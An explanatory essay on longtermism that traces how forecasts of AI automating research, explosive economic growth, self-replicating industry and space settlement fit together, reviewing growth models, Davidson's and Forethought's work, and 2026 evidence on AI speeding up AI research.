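# Artificial intelligence, explosive growth and cosmic expansion in longtermist thought

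## Longtermism and the chain of claims that links AI, growth and space

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. It is a central idea in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many longtermists also think that artificial intelligence could take over human work and research, that the economy could grow faster than it ever has, and that a civilisation of mostly digital minds could spread from Earth to other stars. This outlook combines an ethical view with several forecasts, and one can accept some of these and reject the rest.

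Most longtermist arguments compare actions by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives has the same expected value as saving ten thousand lives for certain. So if the future could hold enormous numbers of people, an action that slightly raises the odds of their existing can rank above one that helps many people today.

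An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that, in the broad sense common in the literature, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settled space. On this view, humanity would have achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. Someone who ranks existential risk above everything else may therefore have already assumed that most of the value lies in space.

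*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. Some writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI as good as a human researcher could work on improving AI.

### The argument in six claims

1. Future lives count as much as present ones, and there could be vastly many of them.
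2. AI could do nearly all human work, including scientific research.
3. Economic growth would then become far faster, perhaps *explosive*: above 30% a year for the whole world, about ten times the modern rate.
4. Growth would carry civilisation into space, where almost all the matter and energy is.
5. Most inhabitants of that civilisation would be digital or otherwise non-human.
6. How the transition to advanced AI goes therefore decides most of the value of the future.

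Claim 1 has a moral part and a numerical part. For the numerical part, Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. They place only about 10⁸ of these in the next hundred years, which looks like a mistake, since about eight billion people are already alive. If the figure is 10¹⁰ instead, the next century contains about one in a million of the expected future lives, which supports equally well the conclusion that nearly everything extinction would destroy lies beyond that century.

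Claims 2 to 5 are forecasts, and each gives a reason to expect the next. Machines that do research would end the shortage of researchers; a vastly larger economy would run short of energy and materials on one planet; and robots cope with vacuum and long journeys better than humans do. These steps don't follow necessarily, since slow experiments could hold growth back even with unlimited researchers, and a very rich civilisation might stay at home. If each of the four forecasts had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four together would have about a 41% chance. That should seriously concern a forecaster, but it matters much less to someone maximising expected value, because an astronomical payoff is still astronomical after being multiplied by 0.41.

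The "therefore" in claim 6 also depends on an unstated premise. The transition can decide most of the future's value only if its effects last, and this matters to people's choices now only if they can predict which way their actions will influence the future. Greaves and Tarsney think the general project of steering the far future has "a strong air of intractability". Extinction is the exception, because it is obviously permanent. Better moral values or political institutions lack such a clear mechanism for persisting, and people have been trying to change them in hundreds of different directions for thousands of years.

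### How the claims came together

Forecasts of machines surpassing humans are older than longtermist ethics. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good then proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; Muehlhauser's timeline dates it to 1965). He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention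 people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's argument makes claim 2 and contains an early form of claim 6.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, had already written about space and its non-human inhabitants. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) argued that robots are cheaper to send into space than people, who need heavy machinery that imitates Earth. Apollo put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, while Viking landed machines on Mars for one billion. He therefore expected space industry to use more and more machines per person. The machines would multiply even faster once the industry needed no people, and once they surpassed humans in intelligence, they would apply their discoveries to themselves. They would "explode into the universe, leaving us behind in a figurative cloud of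 dust". As an alternative to being left behind, he described how a robot surgeon might move a human mind into a computer, a clump of neurons at a time.

Moravec carried these ideas into *Mind Children*, which he dates to October 1988 in *After Life* (1989). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and disputed Good's hope that such intelligence would remain a tool. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a general theory of exponential progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he described intelligence expanding through the universe at the speed of light.

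None of this yet amounted to longtermism. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the connection in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He took his technological expectations partly from Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, and asked what they implied for a utilitarian. If future lives are worth living and count equally, then every second's delay in settling the reachable universe loses an immense number of potential lives. Even so, Bostrom concluded that a small change in the chance of ever settling it matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years and human choices can shift the start date only by years or decades. His estimate was still enormous when he counted only biological humans, so his argument does not depend on claim 5. The argument concerned existential risk in general, and AI was one technology among several.

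In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, took up that concern by surveying the dangers, and judged that risks from technology far exceed those from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on AI-driven growth. His roadmap to the *"Most important century" series* (Karnofsky 2021) announced a run of posts arguing that this century could be the most important of all time. The series summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, starts from AI that automates science and technology. Such AI would restore an old feedback loop, in which more resources led to more people and so to more ideas, but with machines as the new minds. Growth would speed up sharply, and "digital people", conscious beings made of software, could make a stable galaxy-wide civilisation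 possible. The summary includes all six claims, though the moral half of claim 1 is mostly implicit.

Karnofsky claimed little originality. His acknowledgements on Cold Takes credit the influence of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and conversations with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. He had barely read the earlier futurists and supposed that their ideas had reached him through these people.

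William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), written for a general audience, began with the ethics. It argued that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that people today can make their lives go better. MacAskill also wanted to improve values and institutions permanently, which widened claim 6 beyond survival. Forethought, a research organisation, has since widened it further. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on more than whether developers can align AI, that is, get it to pursue the goals they intend, though many people hold that alignment is all that matters. The paper forecasts a century of technological progress in under ten years, and lists other decisions people would face in that time, such as who may own resources beyond Earth and what rights digital beings have. Human deliberation would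 not speed up to match. It would be as if the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived on schedule but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Dates are the weakest part of this tradition. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and Moravec reasoned by analogy with evolution that truly smart machines would exist by 2010. Both were wrong. Vinge's thirty-year forecast, which ran out in 2023, was a near miss of sorts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best language models that year had more general knowledge than any living person but did little better than guess on science questions that required reasoning. This record is a stronger reason to distrust predicted dates than to doubt the mechanism.

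### Where the claims come apart

A longtermist need not accept most of the vision. Greaves and Tarsney define *minimal longtermism* as the view only that, for reasons concerning the far future, it is extremely important for philanthropists, talented people choosing careers, and some policymakers to direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. *Expansive longtermism* goes further in three ways.

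| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| How to improve the far future | Perhaps only by working directly on risks from technology | In many and varied ways, of which reducing those risks is just the clearest |
| Which decisions it bears on | Large grants, career choices, a few areas of regulation | Nearly every decision that nearly anyone makes |
| How much money could move before it stops being true | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | More than 50% of world output |

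The usual argument for longtermism supports the minimal version. One of the population estimates that Greaves and Tarsney cite assumes ten billion people for 1.6 million years, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life without explosive growth, starships or digital minds. If there is a real chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and people can do something about it, the case for AI safety work requires only claim 1 and part of claim 2.

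The expansive version depends on how large the stakes are, because its defenders have to count very small effects. For example, a cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save, which slightly affects economic growth and, in turn, the long-run future, for better or worse. With 10³⁰ or 10⁵² lives at stake, even that effect might outweigh the taste of the breakfast. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument suggestive but inconclusive, and say that nobody knows how to estimate the numbers.

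Greaves and Tarsney work through an example of how the world might divide its money between present consumption and reducing existential risk. Their example assumes that these are the only two uses of money and that returns to both are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to what is already being spent. It also assumes that the world now spends 0.001% of its output on risk reduction, about a billion dollars a year, and that an extra dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. If everyone consumed $500 a year, total consumption would be about 4% of world output. The best ratio of risk spending to consumption is therefore 10 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.04, or 0.0025, so risk reduction should get about 0.25% of output. If the multiple is 10,000 instead of ten, the ratio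 is 2.5 and risk reduction should get about 71% of output. By the same formula, the 2% in the minimal view corresponds to a multiple of about 80, and the 50% in the expansive view to 4,000. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put the multiple at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more.

Both versions are claims about what would be best, and neither settles what anyone has a duty to do. A person could accept the 71% and still think that no generation owes it.

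The claims about growth (claim 3) and space (claim 4) are also separable. Greaves and Tarsney are unconvinced that faster growth does much for the far future while people remain on Earth. Past some level of wealth, more of it adds little to a person's welfare, and the planet can sustain only so many people. Faster growth would therefore bring total welfare to its plateau sooner without raising that plateau. Space settlement could raise it by opening up far more resources, and an earlier start could bring more galaxies within reach, because the expansion of the universe puts some out of reach every year. On this view, claim 3 matters to a longtermist mainly as a route to claim 4. Yet claim 4 could come true without claim 3. Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that even if expansion through the galaxy starts 100,000 years from now, people today still live in the brief period before a nearly lifeless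 galaxy fills up.

Agreeing on the forecasts would not settle priorities either. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, treat radical technological change and expansion into space as separate kinds of future. Even for someone who wants only to maximise total welfare, they find five candidate priorities: preventing extinction, preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, hastening good technology, hastening space settlement, or helping people now on the grounds that nobody can foresee long-run effects. Some of the paper's fourteen authors reject the total-welfare view, and an ethics that gives most weight to suffering could count a larger population as a loss.

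Many people want expansion into space for reasons that do not depend on the moral claims of distant generations. They include effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and company founders who would like to fill the solar system with machines. Moravec made such a case in 1978. He argued that societies compete and those that expand fastest end up dominant, so a country that halted its technology would lose to its rivals and its reasons for halting would cease to matter. He also argued that a whole species that halted would eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it could not survive. He admitted to a more personal motive as well, the hope of living long enough to spend a few aeons exploring the universe.

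## Explosive economic growth from automated work and research

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would double in less than three years and be about 700 times larger after 25. Several standard models of economic growth produce rates at least that high once machines can do everything that workers do. The dispute is over whether the real economy would behave like the models.

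### Three kinds of growth

Growth is *exponential* when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. "Explosive" describes only how fast growth is, so an economy that grew by exactly 30% a year would be growing both explosively and exponentially. Growth is *faster than exponential* when the percentage itself keeps rising. *Singular* growth is an extreme case in which the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date.

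Discussions of AI often conflate growth at an ever-rising percentage rate with singular growth, in which the level of technology reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists usually write the feedback of technology on itself as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology and r measures how strongly past progress helps further progress. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and singular if r is even slightly above 1, so this equation allows no growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that this gap comes from the choice of equation. With dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises forever, yet A is finite at every date. Ord's general test is to add up the time each small gain in A takes as A goes to infinity. Growth is singular only if the total is finite.

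| | Percentage growth rate | Simple equation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | dA/dt = kA | 10% every month |
| Faster than exponential, not singular | Rises without limit, but takes for ever to do so | dA/dt = A log A | 10% one month, then 20%, 30%, 40% and so on |
| Singular | Rises without limit before a fixed date | dA/dt = kA² | Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, all complete within four years |

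Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An equation that goes to infinity in finite time can still fit a long stretch of growth well before it breaks down, much as exponential growth describes the early weeks of an epidemic.

### How automated research could speed up growth

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, often called the idea-production equation:

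dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that a fixed number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

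Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ / A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which happens when technology grows at λn/(1−φ) a year, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/(1−φ) in the US economy. At that value, 3% annual growth in the number of researchers produces slightly less than 1% annual growth in technology. Because researchers can't outnumber the population, population growth eventually determines the rate of technological progress.

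Suppose that AI supplies L. Higher output can pay for more AI researchers, who find more ideas, which raise output again. The growth of L then depends on economic growth instead of births, so growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu write the output of a fully automated economy as AK^β, where K is the stock of machines and computers, and show that growth is singular whenever λ/(1−φ) + β is more than 1. Building a second copy of every factory and data centre should roughly double output, which would put β at about 1. If the first term is 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68. Growth in the model is therefore explosive even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

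If machines take over production but technology stands still, the economy grows faster than today's, but only exponentially. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because machines share a limited number of workers. Once machines do all the work, that limit disappears. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines, so the economy keeps growing by the same percentage. In a survey of the economic theory, first issued in 2023, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research by itself might not transform growth.

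That constant rate could still be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the equivalent of one worker would cost about $15,000 in computing hardware. An economy that invested a fifth of its output would then grow by 30% a year without any new technology. This result is very sensitive to the hardware cost. At $150,000 per AI worker, the same formula gives only about 6%. The calculation also assumes that machines wear out at much less than 30% a year, which may be optimistic for chips. It largely leaves out physical machines, which have their own doubling times.

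### Davidson's report and what followed

Tom Davidson made these models familiar to longtermists. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether economics offered a strong reason to think a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, was too high. Cotra had given an 80% chance that AI would drive world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. Davidson used the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

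Income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, but over the last 10,000 years world growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred to reach 3%. A simple curve that fits the long series reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson explains both trends with the feedback loop from Karnofsky's series, in which more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began having fewer children, which broke the loop and stopped growth from accelerating, but AI might restore the loop.

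He also argued that ordinary growth models, which economists built to explain the steady 2%, usually predict explosive growth when modified so that capital can replace labour. His other argument was more modest. Growth has changed pace before for reasons that nobody fully understands, so 120 steady years don't rule out another change. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible because population growth is slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI.

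Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed the report, thought 30% growth very unlikely. One of his objections was that the tenfold jump from 0.3% to 3% depends heavily on the first number. If early growth was really close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. He argued that history firmly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded part of this but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way and would have been wrong. His reply is a good argument against ruling out 30% because it sounds absurd, but it does little to show that 30% is likely, and Davidson did not claim that it did.

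Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition of explosive growth by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so that a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They then reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation, inputs such as land and energy that spending can't quickly increase, the difficulty of aligning AI, a slow pace of automation, and people's preference for things that other people make. They found none decisive. They considered regulation a serious obstacle, although a lasting one would generally need worldwide coordination against strong incentives to defect. They objected that many of the other arguments come without an estimate of how much growth the supposed limit would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their estimate covers both the automation and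 the growth, so they were considerably more confident than Davidson, whose 30% assumes that the AI exists.

In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster. The idea-production equation shows roughly how much research their forecast requires, because total progress in the equation depends only on how much effective research people or machines have done. If research would otherwise grow by 4% a year and λ is 1, the next hundred years contain about 1,340 times as much research as this year. Fitting that into a decade takes an average workforce 134 times today's, or about a thousand times today's if duplication lowers λ to 0.5. AI labour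 that matched all human researchers and then grew tenfold a year would reach that larger size in three years. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that thinking is the only input, because a century of progress also includes a century of experiments, trials and construction.

### The intelligence explosion as a case of the same equation

Good's intelligence explosion fits this framework if A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing a given level of performance requires. With a fixed stock of computers C, the number of AI researchers that can run at once is C × A. Substituting this for L gives dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ). Growth is faster than exponential, and in this continuous model becomes infinite in finite time, if λ + φ is more than 1, or equivalently if λ/(1−φ) is more than 1. This condition means that doubling the total research effort more than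 doubles the efficiency of the software.

The figure for the whole US economy was 0.32, but Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the figure for software is probably above 1. With steady growth, λ/(1−φ) equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they find that efficiency has probably been growing faster. If so, the first AI systems able to automate AI development completely could produce far more advanced ones within months, without any new chips. Ord notes that this is strictly an explosion in efficiency. The model adds ever more AI workers but doesn't make them cleverer, so it is probably an underestimate.

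The calculation attributes all progress to researchers, but they also need computers for their experiments. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), if computing accounts for two-thirds of what drives research, the return to extra researchers is about a third of what it appears to be. That puts it below 1, so the software loop would die out. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem but think AI researchers could plausibly find ways round it. Past data can't settle the matter because the number of researchers and the amount of computing have grown together, so Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that randomly assigns computing budgets to teams.

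Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. A companion piece puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, since building a chip factory takes far longer than a training run. The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, which reaches a singularity within six years.

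Ord's main result applies to this kind of model. In a differential equation, each improvement contributes to further progress immediately, whereas a real AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, each adds a finite amount, and growth can't be singular however large the additions are. Singular growth needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, as with two years, one year, six months and so on. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

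It seems unlikely that anyone could train a new model instantly, so Ord expects a different sequence. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. This may not reassure the people living through it, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

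Data may be a tighter limit than time. AI learns from examples, and nobody has recorded millions of examples of people doing every job. Simulation helps where success is easy to score. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play itself endlessly and always knew who had won (Transformer, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). Running a hospital is much harder to simulate and score. Davidson responds to this objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), though he grants that they will slow one down. He argues that a network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master both. If automated researchers found an algorithm that learned from as few examples as people do, it would very probably work on real jobs too. Human learning proves that such an algorithm is possible, but not that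 AI could find one with the data already in a data centre. Davidson expects sceptics to raise that question next.

### What if some tasks stay slow?

Many economists have a broader worry, which a small example makes precise. Suppose machines can do 90% of the tasks in an economy, people must do the other 10%, and doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. If the automated tasks become x times as productive as they are today, a simple formula for output as a multiple of today's is [0.9/x + 0.1]^−1.

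| Productivity of automated tasks (x) | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

Output rises at most tenfold, however large x becomes. If machines became infinitely good at only 2% of tasks, output would rise by about 2% under the same formula.

Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, and Benjamin Jones centred his review on it. A single combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, but such productivity hardly shows in national output because corn became so cheap. Farming has shrunk from about half of the US economy to a couple of percent. Computing improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while overall productivity growth, if anything, slowed. People increasingly spend their money on whatever machines are still bad at. Some tasks also resist more machinery even when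 no person is involved. Ten times as many self-driving cars won't get anyone across town faster, and even a brilliant AI physicist who needs a bigger particle collider has to wait for it.

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks *weak links*. He, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones had already shown that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary pace, which would explain why growth has stayed so steady through a century and a half of automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, a 2026 working paper, extends the argument. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to research, arguing that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. One can therefore expect AI to transform software design but do much less for cancer treatment.

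Daron Acemoglu of MIT produced one of the lowest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he judged that over ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66%. His result is compatible with Davidson's because Acemoglu estimated the effects of the AI he could foresee within a decade, while Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do everything.

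The tenfold limit restricts how far output can rise, not how fast. At 30% growth a year, output takes almost nine years to multiply by ten, so an economy could grow explosively for most of a decade before the last 10% of tasks held it back. The limit can also rise, because people whose tasks machines have taken over could switch to the remaining ones. If workers were evenly spread across tasks to begin with and all of them could switch without loss of skill, the remaining tasks would have ten times as much labour, and output could rise a hundredfold. Machines might also learn some of those tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough.

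Davidson's reply to Benjamin Jones was more concrete. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume a million dollars' worth. If AI let everyone live like them, output would rise a hundredfold, and over 18 years that would be growth of about 30% a year. So a huge increase doesn't require goods that nobody has yet imagined. But much of what rich people buy is land in desirable places and other people's time, and AI can't simply make more of either.

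The disagreement is mainly about what share of the work AI can't do, and for how long. If that share is 10%, the weak-link formula allows a boom unlike anything in history, but if it is 50%, output can at most double.

### Evidence from 2026

Researchers have begun to measure the software loop while it is running. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and human staff stopped growing. By their test, it would if the product of three numbers is more than 1.

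The first number is the return to research, a more general form of λ/(1−φ). They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. The third is how much better AI gets when its software becomes more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, AI gains about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The second is how much a one-point gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and there is hardly any evidence for its size. Each point would have to add at least 15% for the product of the three numbers to reach about 1 (1 × 0.15 × 6.5). One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

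They then roughly estimated the missing number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%. Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and because labour is only one input to research. On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have added more to productivity than the first.

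The verdict is also uncertain. The same paper lists estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the required gain per point falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop passes. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster, the return to research is lower and the loop is further from passing. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and says it can't rule out a rapid and lengthy acceleration.

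The AI companies' own figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by mid-2026 as in 2024, and in April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time. At OpenAI, a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending is a measure of research input, and the amount of code written is a poor measure of research output.

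Results are a better test, and they have been modest. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. A further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the same task with budgets of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. However, the models started from a program that people had already heavily optimised. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that pick quickly from the low branches but cannot reach the higher ones.

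Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop could accelerate without doing much for the rest of the economy. Success at improving an algorithm is easy to measure, and AI might improve quickly at that, and at mathematics and programming, while remaining mediocre at messier work. A software explosion would then mostly affect the computer industry for some time. It could also meet resistance. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

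Forecasters and businesses mostly expect slower change than the models predict. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

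Economists have been more cautious still. In the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find in 2021, every expert gave a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, and their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey reminded them of growth in the twentieth century, but did not mention the longer acceleration before that or ask them to imagine machines that could do their jobs.

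## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

An *industrial explosion* is a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named it in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. Software can't do physical construction, so even brilliant AI would have to work with existing factories until it could build others. A whole network of mines, mills, chip plants and assembly lines would reproduce itself together, as a single robot is unlikely to build its own copy.

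Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than manufacturing and construction do, and office work leaves far more records for AI to learn from than plumbing does. They also expect it to be slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do so. Even with a perfect robot design, building the first few million robots would take years, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a good AI model as soon as it is trained.

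The two explosions could then reinforce each other through the chip-production loop Forethought describes, because AI running on the new chips could design better robots to build more chip factories.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. The first is *AI-directed human labour*, in which people do the physical work while AI watches through phones and sensors and tells them how to do it better. They estimate that this guidance would double what each worker produces and that better organisation would triple what firms produce. Output would double again as people who had lost office jobs took up manual ones. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about tenfold.

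That looks too high, because it assumes that AI could bring ordinary workers and firms close to the level of the very best. Ten times the output would also need roughly ten times the steel and electricity, which well-directed workers can't supply without more mines and power stations.

In the *autonomous factories* stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots, so the number of people no longer limits production. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. Judging by other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would last a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, so infinitely many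 doublings would take six years in total. This is singular growth in Ord's sense, so some physical limit has to stop it.

The third stage is *nanotechnology*, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Small things are faster to build, and bacteria can double in hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Davidson and Hadshar look instead at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Rats are stronger and cleverer but breed more slowly, which moves the estimated doubling time towards weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they need plenty of food made by other organisms, whereas a robot economy would have to produce its own inputs.

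Davidson and Hadshar also extended the learning curves until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which would allow a billion times as many humanoid robots as had been built by 2025. Depending on the curve, the doubling time fell to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is absurd, which shows that learning curves are of little use for predicting production a billion times larger.

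### A doubling time from two numbers

The estimate of one year rests mainly on the ratio of a factory's physical capital to the value it adds each year. A factory with $1 billion of buildings and machines that adds $1 billion of value a year, in the form of new buildings and machines, can produce its own equivalent in a year. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing in 2022, using data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). They give the physical capital as $5.4 billion and the value added as $2.6 billion, but both figures must be in trillions. All private equipment and structures in the United States are worth about $27 trillion, according to BEA data. Manufacturing's share of that would be a fifth if its capital were $5.4 trillion, but only one five-thousandth if it were $5.4 billion.

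The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which is 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. This is how long the existing factories would take to duplicate themselves if the new ones stood idle until then. If the new factories start producing immediately, the doubling time is 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure to account for robots having to replace labour, which makes up roughly half of costs, and for automated factories being able to run day and night. They think skilled AI management might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, and their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

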